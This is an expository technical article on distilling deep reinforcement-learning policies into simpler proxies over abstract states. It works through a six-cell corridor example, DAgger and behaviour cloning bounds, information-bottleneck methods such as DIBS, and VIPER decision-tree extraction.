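# Distilling a Deep Reinforcement-Learning Expert into a Simpler Policy over Abstract States

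## The expert, the proxy policy and three meanings of fidelity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical reward. The program acts, its environment changes, and it receives a reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm shifts the program towards actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network, often with millions of weights, that takes a full description of the current situation and outputs an action. These networks play video games and control robots well, but nobody can predict what one will do by reading its weights.

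In distillation, an engineer keeps the trained network as an expert and builds a simpler policy, the proxy, to behave as the expert does. The proxy may just be a smaller network, or it may also have a simpler input. In that case, a rule sorts the many possible situations into a modest number of groups, called abstract states, and the proxy responds only to the group. Grouping is the more drastic step because the proxy can no longer react to differences between situations in the same group. How much this matters depends on what the proxy has to preserve, which could be the expert's actions, its score, or the way one group of situations leads to the next. Even in a corridor of six cells, a proxy can preserve one of these without preserving all three.

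### States, policies and return

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to each state or, if it is stochastic, a probability to each action in each state. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Many authors discount it by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t, with γ a little below 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards.

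For example, suppose a walker starts every episode in cell 1 of a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 6. Reaching cell 6, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The two actions, walk and jump, each move the walker one cell forward, except that walking from cell 4 ends the episode because a gap separates it from cell 5. The expert walks in cells 1, 2, 3 and 5 and jumps in cell 4, so its undiscounted return is 1.

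### From ground states to abstract states

A ground state is a state in full detail, as the expert receives it. An abstraction function φ maps each ground state s to an abstract state φ(s). *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. A grid N cells wide and M cells long has N × M ground states. The best action does not depend on the sideways coordinate, so a φ that keeps only the distance along the hall leaves M abstract states.

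A policy π over the abstract states then induces a policy on the full state space, under which the proxy takes the action π(φ(s)) in ground state s. At each step, φ maps the current ground state to an abstract state, and π picks the action for that abstract state. The environment still transitions between ground states, since the abstraction changes only the proxy's input.

In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) call π(φ(s)) a derived policy and prove that it behaves as expected. If φ groups two ground states together, every derived policy must give each action the same probability in both. A finer φ, which draws more distinctions, allows every policy that a coarser one allows and usually more. Coarsening may still do no harm, as in Abel's hallway, if the desired policy never used the lost distinctions.

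The usual starting point for distillation in deep reinforcement learning is *Policy Distillation* (2015) by Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who copied deep Q-networks trained on Atari games. A deep Q-network estimates the discounted return that would follow each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Rusu and colleagues recorded the expert's estimates as it played, then trained a new network, the student, on these estimates and the game frames rather than on abstract states. They compared several training targets. On the game Breakout, a student the same size as the expert reached 34% of the expert's score when it learned to match the estimates by squared error, 78% when it learned only the top action, and 95% when it learned a sharpened probability distribution over the actions. They argue that squared error did badly because the choice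 of action often depends on tiny differences between estimates, and squared error hardly penalises mistakes of that size.

Smaller students, with 25%, 7% and 4% of the expert's weights, averaged 108%, 102% and 84% of the expert's score over ten games. The smallest student's results varied widely by game, with 21% of the expert's score on Space Invaders and 137% on Seaquest. All of these students still took the full stack of frames as input, so the procedure compressed the network but not the state. "Copy" may not be the right word for the smallest student on Seaquest, because to outscore the expert by more than a third it must be doing something the expert does not do.

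### What a faithful copy preserves

Fidelity of actions means that the proxy chooses the action the expert would choose. The common measure is action agreement, the share of states in which the two policies choose the same action. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing which states were included, because agreement over the states the expert visits, weighted by how often it visits them, can differ from agreement over the states the proxy reaches when it is in control. For stochastic policies, the measure is instead a distance between the two policies' action distributions.

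Fidelity of return measures whether the proxy collects as much total reward as the expert, on average, from the same starting states, regardless of how each collects it.

Fidelity of dynamics concerns an abstract model, which is a set of transition probabilities between abstract states. The model is exact if the probabilities for each abstract state hold from every ground state grouped into it. Someone who knows only the current abstract state can then predict the next one as well as someone who knows the ground state.

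In the corridor, the crudest φ groups cells 1 to 5 into one abstract state and keeps the goal separate. This allows two deterministic proxies, and the one with higher action agreement never reaches the goal. It always walks, which matches the expert in 4 of the 5 cells where the expert acts, but it falls into the gap and earns nothing. The other proxy always jumps. It matches the expert in only 1 of the 5 cells but earns the full reward in the same five steps.

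With two abstract states, "walk" for cells 1, 2, 3 and 5 and "jump" for cell 4, the proxy reproduces every action of the expert, and therefore every trajectory and the return. An abstract model built on the same grouping gets some transition probabilities wrong. To build one, Abel gives each ground state in a group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the true transition probabilities. Equal weights are the natural choice here because the expert passes through each cell once per episode. Cells 1 and 2 lead to another "walk" cell, cell 3 leads to "jump", and cell 5 leads to the goal, so from "walk" the model gives probability 1/2 to "walk", 1/4 to "jump" and 1/4 to the goal. It therefore predicts a 1/4 chance of reaching the goal in one step from the start, cell 1, where the true chance is zero.

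| Grouping of cells 1 to 5 | Proxy's rule | Agreement over the expert's visited cells | Return | Modelled chance of reaching the goal in one step from cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one group | Always walk | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| All in one group | Always jump | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| "Walk" (1, 2, 3, 5) and "jump" (4) | Walk in one, jump in the other | 5/5 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Every cell apart | As the expert | 5/5 | 1 | 0 |

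The last column describes the expert's own run under each grouping. Splitting off the jump cell perfects the actions but makes the forecast of that run slightly worse.

The two-state model exactly predicts the average episode length, five steps, and the average number of jumps, one. But half of its episodes reach the goal without a jump, which cannot happen in the real corridor. With γ = 0.9, it predicts a return of about 0.72 from the start, while the expert gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Changing the weights does not help, because any positive weight on cell 5 makes the goal reachable in one step from cell 1, and a weight of zero makes the goal unreachable.

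The underlying fault is that the abstract states have lost the Markov property. A "walk" leads to the goal if and only if it follows a "jump", so predicting its outcome requires history that the current abstract state does not record. Vereecken and colleagues construct a similar case, in which an abstraction merges two states reached by different first actions, so the result of the next action depends on which action came before. Abel considers such models inevitably wrong but thinks they may still be useful. That seems right for an engineer who only wants to run the proxy, since the proxy acts in the real corridor and does not use the model. It is less reassuring if the aim was to verify the expert's behaviour by computing on the model.

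A grouping that preserves the corridor's dynamics exactly must keep all six cells separate. Only cell 5 leads to the goal, so cell 5 cannot share a group with any other cell. Only cell 4 leads to cell 5, so cell 4 must also be alone, and so on down to cell 1. A grouping that preserves the dynamics exactly is called a bisimulation, in which states in the same group have the same labels or rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. Approximate versions exist, with bounds on the resulting error, but an exact bisimulation does not reduce the number of states in the corridor.

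### One abstract state per action

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies abstractions by what merged states must have in common. The strictest class, bisimulation, requires equal rewards and equal transition probabilities into every abstract state. The next three classes, in order of increasing looseness, require merged states to share the value of every action under every policy, the value of every action under optimal play, or the best action and its value. The loosest class, π*-irrelevance, requires only that the optimal policy take the same action in all the merged states. Any grouping that meets one of these conditions also meets all the looser ones.

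The expert's policy can take the place of the optimal one as long as it is deterministic, even if it is not optimal. Let φ map each ground state to an abstract state labelled with the action the expert takes there, and let π take that action. The proxy π then agrees with the expert in every state and needs no more abstract states than there are actions. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so 18 abstract states are enough to reproduce any deterministic expert on any of them.

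Assigning a stack of frames to one of the 18 abstract states requires working out what the expert would do, and the obvious way is to run the expert. For the deep Q-networks that Rusu and colleagues copied, φ would then be a network of about 1.7 million weights, followed by a lookup table with 18 rows. This moves the complexity from π into φ without reducing it. A small number of abstract states therefore doesn't show by itself that a policy is simpler, so a claim to have simplified one must also state the size and form of φ.

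Even this guarantee fails when the expert is stochastic. An exact copy can merge only states with the same action probabilities, so it needs one abstract state for each distinct action distribution, and there may be as many of these as there are ground states. An approximate copy can use fewer abstract states, and Abel bounds the value lost for several kinds of approximate grouping.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the result that the optimal policy of the abstract model is also optimal in the ground process under all the stricter classes of abstraction, but can be suboptimal under π*-irrelevance, which groups states by optimal action alone. Q-learning on the abstract states can go wrong in the same way. Their example is a grid world whose states have four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Grouping by optimal action keeps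 only one coordinate, the smallest description of any they tried, and standard planning on that description produces a policy that is suboptimal in the full world. Such a φ can store a good policy that is already known but may not support finding one. This doesn't affect pure copying, since the expert supplies the actions, but it matters to anyone who hopes to retrain or improve the proxy inside its abstract states.

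### Why small errors compound

So far we have assumed that φ is perfect. In practice, we fit φ and π to a finite record of the expert's choices, and some disagreement remains. The simplest method is plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, which runs the expert, collects state-action pairs, and trains the proxy on them by supervised learning. The trained proxy can be expected to be accurate on states from the same distribution as the training data. But once the proxy is in control, that distribution changes because the proxy's own actions determine which states come next.

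Suppose the gap in the corridor has a floor and a ladder, so that a fall no longer ends the episode. The expert would climb out if it were at the bottom, but it never falls, so its record contains no examples from there. A proxy that makes one mistake in cell 4 lands in a ground state that was not used to fit φ, so the abstract state φ assigns to it is arbitrary. If that abstract state is "walk", the proxy pushes against the wall until time runs out.

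Much the same happened in a real experiment in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which trained controllers to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a near-optimal planner. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned controller sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, a position absent from its training data, and stayed there. More demonstrations didn't help, because they showed the same good play.

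Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let an episode last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost of a policy. If the proxy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the expert's visited states, then

J(proxy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

T is squared because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a chance of about ε at each, and nothing limits the cost of the remaining steps, of which there may be nearly T. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra term is 100, the highest cost an episode can have, so 99% agreement on the expert's states guarantees nothing about performance over a 100-step episode.

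It is a worst case, but some problems come near it. Ross and colleagues quote an example from sequence prediction, in which a predictor errs with probability ε when it receives the correct previous output. If it has to use its own previous output instead, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps at ε = 0.01, compared with 1 if it always received the correct one. But Rusu and colleagues trained their students entirely on Atari games that the expert played, with 5% random actions mixed in to cover more states, and most of the students still performed well.

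### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which takes training states from the proxy's own runs and their labels from the expert.

1. Run the expert, record the visited states and its action in each, and train a first proxy on the record.
2. Run the current proxy and record the states that it reaches. In early rounds the expert may take over for a fraction of the steps, so that a poor proxy does not spend whole episodes stuck.
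3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs of state and expert action to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new proxy on the whole collection and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep whichever proxy performs best in validation.

In the corridor with the ladder, when a proxy first falls into the gap, the expert labels the floor of the gap "climb". This example joins the data, and later proxies can learn from it to get out. Step 3 takes a lot of work when the expert is a person, but a trained network needs only one forward pass to label each state, so DAgger suits distillation well.

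The guarantee improves to

J(proxy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant,

after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. Here ε is the average error of the best available proxy on the states that DAgger collected. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a loss function of a well-behaved (strongly convex) kind. The quantity u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With a ladder in the gap, u is a few steps' worth, and for T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 3 the extra cost is 3 plus the constant. Without the ladder one false step forfeits everything, u can be as large as T, and the square returns. DAgger teaches a proxy to recover and has little to offer where recovery is impossible.

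Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with simple linear controllers. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a controller cloned from a human driver kept falling off the track no matter how much training data it had. DAgger produced a controller that never fell off after 15 rounds of training, with about 1,000 data points per round. In Super Mario Bros., where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's best controller covered about 3,000 units on average and eventually got past obstacles where the cloned controller got stuck.

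In *Distilling Policy Distillation*, Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) examined the same choice for experts trained by reinforcement learning. They point out that an almost deterministic expert visits only a small part of the state space, even if its training prepared it for much more, so a student trained only on the expert's trajectories cannot learn what the expert would do elsewhere. In 1,000 random grid worlds, students that generated their own training trajectories matched the expert more closely on the states that students actually reach. The trade-off between speed of convergence and fidelity of replication depends on whose trajectories are used for training.

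Later work is more favourable to plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a proxy more the less probability it gives to the expert's action. They prove that, for a deterministic expert and a proxy that applies one rule at all time steps, the shortfall in return grows only linearly with episode length for a given number of demonstrations. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with experts trained by reinforcement learning, the normalised shortfall did not grow as episodes got longer. The older inequality still holds for a given error rate, but the new analysis changes the number of demonstrations needed.

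Their main results, however, assume that the expert belongs to the class of policies from which the proxy is chosen. A proxy over a small set of abstract states usually violates that assumption by design. If φ merges states in which the expert acts differently, some disagreement is unavoidable, and no training scheme, including DAgger, can reduce ε below it. In the one-state corridor with the fatal gap, the expert's run gives DAgger four "walk" labels and one "jump", and each later run of the walking proxy adds three "walk" labels and one "jump". The majority label is therefore always "walk", so the proxy keeps walking into the gap. A proxy that always jumps is also available and would earn the full reward, but DAgger doesn't select it because it disagrees with the expert too often.

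Czarnecki and colleagues found that training may never converge when a student generates its own trajectories and learns from both the environment's reward and the expert's choices. In their counterexample, a small decision process, the expert distinguishes two states that the student has to treat as one, and the student's policy oscillates between actions indefinitely. Adding a reward term that penalises disagreement with the expert at the next step restores convergence.

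## Compressing an expert by information theory

A coarse φ that forces some disagreement with the expert may still be useful if the disagreement barely reduces performance. In *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019) treated this trade-off as data compression. They asked how many abstract states an agent needs to act much like an expert demonstrator.

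Their method needs the expert's action probabilities in every ground state and how often the expert visits each state, with later visits discounted. A trained network can provide both, since an engineer can query it in any state and run it as often as necessary. The method does not use the reward.

### Rate, distortion and the information bottleneck

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a random variable X,

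H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the value of X. In the corridor, the expert walks in four of its five cells and jumps in the other, so the abstract states "walk" and "jump" have an entropy of 0.72 bits. Two equally common abstract states would have 1 bit. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

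D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)],

measures how poorly a distribution q stands in for a distribution p. It is zero if the two are equal and infinite if q rules out something that p allows.

Rate-distortion theory deals with lossy compression. A source produces a message x, an encoder turns it into a shorter code, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̃. The rate is the number of bits the code carries about the message. The distortion is the average damage, according to some chosen measure d(x, x̃). For every tolerable distortion D there is a lowest possible rate,

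R(D) = min I(X; X̃), over all encodings with average distortion of at most D.

To find an encoding on this curve, one minimises I(X; X̃) + β·E[d(x, x̃)], where β is the weight on distortion, in bits per unit of distortion. At β = 0 the best code carries no information about the message, and as β grows the code becomes longer and more accurate. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a simple iterative procedure, converges to the global optimum.

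Choosing d is difficult for images, however. Inverting the colours of a game frame changes every pixel but may change nothing that matters for play. In Tishby, Pereira and Bialek's information bottleneck, the user instead names a second variable Y that the code should help to predict. The distortion is then the KL divergence between the distribution of Y given the message and the distribution of Y given the code. In distillation, the message is the ground state, the code is the abstract state and Y is the expert's action. Two ground states count as similar if the expert's action probabilities in them are similar, whatever the states look like. But the bottleneck's algorithm finds only a local optimum, and a closely related problem is NP-hard.

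The standard bottleneck may assign a message to several codes at random, whereas φ normally assigns each ground state to one abstract state. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, obtained fixed assignments by replacing the mutual information between message and code with the entropy of the code. The two differ by the randomness of the assignment, which the standard version in effect rewards. In their tests on synthetic data with 256 possible messages, the standard version at low β tended to spread every message evenly over all the available codes. Such an assignment carries no information, so its rate is zero, but it uses every code. The entropy version assigned every message to a single code, which is preferable when the goal is to have few abstract states. It also ran two to five times faster.

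### The objective and its substitute

The quantity that Abel and colleagues would like to minimise is

J(φ) = |S_φ| + β·E[V_expert(s) − V_proxy(s)],

where |S_φ| is the number of abstract states and the expectation runs over the expert's visited states. It prices fidelity of return directly, with β as the number of abstract states one would pay for a unit of value. They know of no efficient way to minimise it, so they minimise a substitute:

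Ĵ(φ) = H(S_φ) + β·E[D(π_expert(·|s) ‖ π_proxy(·|φ(s)))].

Entropy takes the place of the count, and fidelity of actions takes the place of fidelity of return.

Entropy gives little weight to rarely used abstract states. Nine extra abstract states, each visited once in a thousand steps, add only about 0.1 bits in total. Abel proves in his thesis that the number of abstract states with a visiting probability above a threshold δ is at most H/(δ log₂(1/δ)), where H is the entropy. This bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and four equally common abstract states, it allows up to 30. It is also wrong for a single abstract state, which has zero entropy and therefore a bound of zero. Adding 1 to the right-hand side corrects the bound for any δ up to 1/4. The link is still close enough to justify using entropy as a stand-in for the number of abstract states.

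### The DIBS algorithm

The Deterministic Information Bottleneck for State abstraction (DIBS) algorithm minimises Ĵ. It maintains the grouping φ, the frequency ρ of each abstract state, and the proxy's action probabilities π in each abstract state.

1. Assign every ground state to a random group, with as many groups available as there are ground states, and start from arbitrary values of ρ and π.
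2. For each ground state s, score every group g by log ρ(g) − β·D(π_expert(·|s) ‖ π(·|g)), and move s to the group with the highest score.
3. Set ρ(g) to the total frequency with which the expert visits the ground states now in g.
4. Set π(·|g) to the average of the expert's action probabilities over those ground states, weighted by how often the expert visits each.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until φ, ρ and π change by no more than a small tolerance.

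The score in step 2 trades off two terms. The term log ρ(g) favours groups that are already large, which Strouse and Schwab describe as a "rich-get-richer" scheme, while the KL term keeps a ground state out of groups that act differently from the expert there. Once a group is empty, it stays empty, because its log ρ(g) is minus infinity. The score depends on s only through the expert's action probabilities, so ground states with identical probabilities end up in the same group, even if they are far apart or lead to different states.

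If the corridor expert takes a random action 5% of the time, it picks its preferred action with probability 0.975. This calculation ignores the few runs that the noise cuts short. With the groups "walk" and "jump", the KL divergence from the jump cell to the "walk" group is about 5.02 bits. The jump cell scores log₂(1/5) = −2.32 in the "jump" group and −0.32 − 5.02β in the "walk" group, so it stays in the "jump" group if β is above about 0.40.

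Ĵ gives a different threshold. Keeping two groups adds 0.72 bits of entropy to Ĵ, while merging them adds 0.58 bits of expected KL divergence, multiplied by β. Two groups therefore give a lower Ĵ only if β exceeds about 1.24. When β is between 0.40 and 1.24, DIBS keeps two groups if it finds them, although one group would give a lower Ĵ. If it reaches one group, it can't return to two. The result depends heavily on the random start. *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (2026), which describes the method for ordinary data clustering, prescribes using several random starts and keeping the solution with the most mutual information.

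The large-group bonus can also cause a rare but decisive state to be merged into a larger group. In a longer corridor with a single gap, the jump cell makes up a smaller share of the expert's visits. At β = 1, step 2 moves the jump cell into the "walk" group when the expert acts in 34 or more cells. The resulting proxy jumps the gap only about 5% of the time, even though its expected KL divergence from the expert is only 0.13 bits.

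### From KL divergence to lost value

Abel and colleagues connect the KL term to return through a lemma. If the expected KL divergence between two policies is at most k over some distribution of states, the expected difference in value over the same states is at most

√(2k) · VMax,

where VMax is an upper bound on the value of any state, equal to the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. With k = 0.02 the limit is 20% of VMax. With k = 1/2 it reaches VMax, so from there on the lemma is vacuous: no policy could lose more. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a limit on the total difference between two sets of probabilities. (These bounds are at their tightest with natural logarithms, which the figures in the rest of this subsection use.)

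The lemma understates the possible loss, though. Its proof counts the loss from the proxy choosing a different action now but omits the differences that arise later, after both policies have taken the same action. In an example with one state and two actions, "stay" gives a reward of 1 and returns to the state, while "quit" gives no reward and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, an expert that always stays has a value of 100, and a proxy that quits 1% of the time has a value of about 50. Here k is about 0.01, so by the lemma the loss should be no more than 14.

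A correct bound has to grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove that the loss from the starting states is at most 2√2·R_max·√k/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward and k is an average over the states the expert visits. They also give an example showing that this bound can be improved by at most a constant factor. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a smaller constant, and its bound simplifies to R_max·√(k/2)/(1 − γ)². Even this bound becomes vacuous once k reaches 2(1 − γ)², which is 0.0002 for γ = 0.99 and far below 1/2. Foster and colleagues show that the linear growth in lost return they prove for deterministic experts does not extend to stochastic ones. With a stochastic expert and rewards at every step, quadratic dependence on episode length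 is unavoidable in the worst case.

Minimising the KL term is still reasonable because a smaller k also lowers the valid bounds. But any k likely to be reached in practice guarantees little about return over a long horizon, so the evidence for DIBS has to come from running the proxies.

### Four Rooms

The main experiment uses Four Rooms, an 11 by 11 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner, where the episode ends. Each of the four moves goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. The discount factor is 0.99.

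The expert is the optimal policy with 5% random actions, which keep the KL divergences finite. Without them, DIBS could never put a ground state in a group whose policy gave zero probability to the expert's action in that state, whatever the value of β. Abel and colleagues ran DIBS 500 times with β between 0 and 4 and measured the value of the resulting proxies.

At β = 0, DIBS put the whole grid into one abstract state on average, and the best proxies lost about 0.45 in value relative to the expert, in a task where no policy can earn more than 1. The loss shrank quickly as β rose, and from β of about 1 the proxy was almost as good as the expert. Two abstract states were enough for a policy nearly as effective as the expert's, which makes sense because the route from the bottom left to the top right consists mostly of moves up and to the right. Some proxies did slightly better than the expert,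 whose random actions slightly reduced its value.

The published maps show four abstract states at β = 1, five at β = 2 and nine at β = 20. The four states at β = 1 correspond roughly to the four moves, with one region each for "up", "right" and so on. All three maps support a policy about as good as the expert's, so the extra states at higher β brought closer agreement on action probabilities but did not visibly increase the return. Under the published update rule, nine states require at least nine different sets of action probabilities. An expert that chose a single best move plus uniform noise would produce only four, so this expert presumably mixed its moves in some cells, perhaps where two were equally good.

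Abel and colleagues also tested SIBS, a stochastic variant based on the standard bottleneck, in which a ground state can belong to several abstract states with different probabilities. SIBS barely improved until β reached 1, after which it also nearly matched the expert. They suspect that the space of probabilistic groupings is harder to search.

The objective suggests another explanation. Splitting the ground states into groups reduces the expected KL divergence by the mutual information between the group and the expert's action, which cannot exceed the information that the group carries about the ground state. When β is below 1, any grouping that carries information raises the information term by more than it lowers the weighted KL term, so the true optimum carries none. On this reading, SIBS found the right answer below β = 1, and DIBS got its better proxies there by luck, because it stopped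 at local optima. If so, β in these results is not a reliable weight on lost value. An engineer would do better to run DIBS at many settings and choose a proxy by its measured return.

### Breakout

DIBS needs a table of all the ground states, which is impossible for Atari frames. For the game Breakout, Abel and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder on an approximation to the SIBS objective. This kind of neural network normally compresses an image into a short random code and then reconstructs the image, but here the decoder produced action probabilities instead. The expert was a network trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which produces action probabilities directly.

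The encoder had the same first four layers as the expert and mapped each stack of frames to a Gaussian distribution over codes of 25 real numbers. Training penalised the KL divergence between this distribution and a fixed reference distribution. This divergence is an upper limit on the information in the code. Training also penalised β times the KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the proxy's. The expert played the 2,000 training episodes.

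As in Four Rooms, a higher β brought the proxy closer to the expert. To see what the codes contained, Abel and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the screen from them. The reconstructions were poor at β = 2, but at β = 2,048 they showed the paddle's position and the shape of the bricks. Abel cautions that the reconstructions may reflect what is easy to reconstruct as much as what the codes represent.

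The proxy's score levelled off below the expert's. The authors suspect that 25 numbers are too few. Another possible cause is that the proxy trained only on states the expert visited.

The Breakout proxy also leaves open the original question of whether the expert's behaviour reduces to a few discrete situations. Its code consists of 25 real numbers, which can take infinitely many values, so it does not give a finite set of abstract states. And because the encoder repeats the expert's early layers, most of the processing of the screen still happens in φ. The experiment does show that limiting information can control how closely a proxy follows an Atari expert.

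### Is one abstract state per action enough?

Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that one abstract state per action would be enough, and they give three reasons for wanting something else. They aimed to do more than replicate the expert, so their reasons should be tested separately for a proxy that only has to copy it.

One reason is that such a grouping cannot reproduce a stochastic expert exactly. This also applies to copying if the expert's action probabilities matter, as they may with an A2C expert. In Four Rooms, however, the expert was stochastic only because it was deliberately made so.

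They also want abstract states that make later learning easier, which grouping by action does not ensure. That objection does not apply to a proxy that only has to copy the expert, and it is not clear that DIBS avoids the problem. Its score uses nothing about a ground state except the expert's action probabilities, so at high β it approaches one abstract state per distinct set of probabilities. This is grouping by action, extended to stochastic experts.

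Abel's thesis tests Q-learning from scratch in Four Rooms, using groupings from DIBS. Over 100 episodes, the grouping from β = 1 gave the best results, ahead of Q-learning on the full grid, so the groupings can speed up early learning in a small task. Over 1,000 episodes, Q-learning on the full grid did best, because every grouping restricts the policies that Q-learning can reach.

The remaining reason is that grouping by action is lossless, whereas rate-distortion theory also covers lossy compression. This matters little for a deterministic expert, because the number of groups is already small and a lossy grouping could reduce it only by introducing errors. It matters much more for a stochastic expert with thousands of slightly different action distributions, where DIBS offers a principled way to decide which to merge. Ĵ does not include the computation needed to evaluate φ in either case.

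### Extensions and later work

The thesis addresses several questions that the 2019 paper left open. The original method weights states by how often the expert visits them, a weakness that DAgger was designed to correct. Abel tried a version that runs DIBS in rounds and weights the ground states in each round by how often the learner visits them. It converged every time in Four Rooms, though he has no proof that it must converge. For β above 2, it produced policies close to the expert's in value.

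For continuous states, the thesis describes work led by Kavosh Asadi in which a neural network gives each ground state a probability of belonging to each of a fixed number of abstract states. Training maximises the probability of the actions in recorded trajectories. The set of abstract states is finite again, unlike in the Breakout proxy, but a person has to choose its size in advance.

Other work changes what the abstract states should preserve. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) uses a neural version of the bottleneck to find discrete abstract states that preserve rewards and transitions. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) compresses the learner's model of the environment, and an extension also selects a state abstraction to go with the compressed model.

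*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) is the most direct successor, compressing states and actions together without an expert. Compressing actions helps when different actions play the same role in different states. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" requires a different command depending on which leg is on the ground. Rosas measures distortion with a bisimulation metric, which compares two state-action pairs by their immediate rewards and the distance between their next states, defined recursively. The objective has separate terms for the information kept about states and about actions, so one can see which of the two can be compressed in a given task.

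Planning begins with a coarse abstraction and moves to a finer one when the remaining error in solving the abstract problem falls to the level of the distortion. A theorem supports this rule by bounding the total error in value by the sum of the remaining error and the distortion, divided by 1 − γ. But the theorem uses the worst distortion over all states, while the experiments track the average, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the experiments.

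The table shows how much of each task the abstraction retained when its policy first reached optimal performance. The percentages compare effective sizes, which give less weight to rarely used labels. "Exact grouping" merges only state-action pairs with identical consequences.

| Task | State-action pairs | Kept by exact grouping | Kept by Rosas's method | States kept | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
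| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

Exact bisimulation on states alone merged no states in any of the three tasks, just as in the corridor. Rosas's method compressed mainly states in Four Rooms and mainly actions in Taxi, where picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few places. In another task, where the goal is to keep a ring of computers running, the share of information needed to reach 99% of the best return fell as the ring grew.

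DIBS kept four abstract states for a grid of at most 121 cells, about 3%, while Rosas's method kept 37% of the states in its version of Four Rooms. The set-ups and measures differ, but a gap in this direction is expected. DIBS only has to record what the expert does in each cell, whereas Rosas's method uses a bisimulation metric, which also preserves where each action leads. Replication alone doesn't require that extra detail. It would help in predicting the proxy's behaviour from an abstract model, but so far Rosas's method works only on tasks small enough to list in full, with all rewards and transition probabilities known.

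## Decision trees extracted from neural policies

DIBS and Rosas's method both start from a complete list of ground states, which does not exist when a state consists of continuous measurements such as angles and speeds. A decision tree does not need this list because it passes each ground state through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one variable with a threshold, until the state reaches a leaf that specifies an action. Each leaf is an abstract state, the tests make up φ, and the proxy takes the action at the leaf. Because φ no longer contains a neural network, the size of the tree is a fair measure of the whole proxy's complexity.

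A tree for the corridor expert first tests whether the cell number is at most 3, and walks if it is. Otherwise it tests whether the number is at most 4, and jumps if it is or walks if not. The tree needs three leaves for two actions because the walking cells lie on both sides of cell 4 and a leaf can hold only an unbroken range. With several variables, each leaf covers a box. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, call such partitions axis-parallel. The number of leaves is therefore the number of boxes used to describe where the proxy takes each action. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests and 2L − 1 nodes, so any one of these counts gives the other two.

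### How VIPER works

The standard way to extract a tree from a trained network is VIPER. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces it as an extension of DAgger that uses the expert's estimates of return as well as its actions. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return if the proxy takes action a in state s and the expert acts afterwards, and let V(s) be the expected return if the expert acts from state s onward.

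Each round begins as in DAgger: the current tree runs, the expert labels the states it visits, and these join the labelled states from earlier rounds. VIPER then draws a new training set from this pool, picking each state with a probability proportional to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a).

It fits the next tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly picks the test that best separates the labels. The final tree is again the one that performs best in validation.

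The sampling weight is the return lost by taking the worst available action. In the corridor with the fatal gap, the weight is 0 in cells 1, 2, 3 and 5, where walking and jumping do equally well, and 1 in cell 4. The new training set therefore contains only cell 4, so even a tree with a single leaf learns to jump everywhere and earns the full reward. With the same single abstract state, DAgger produces a policy that keeps walking into the gap.

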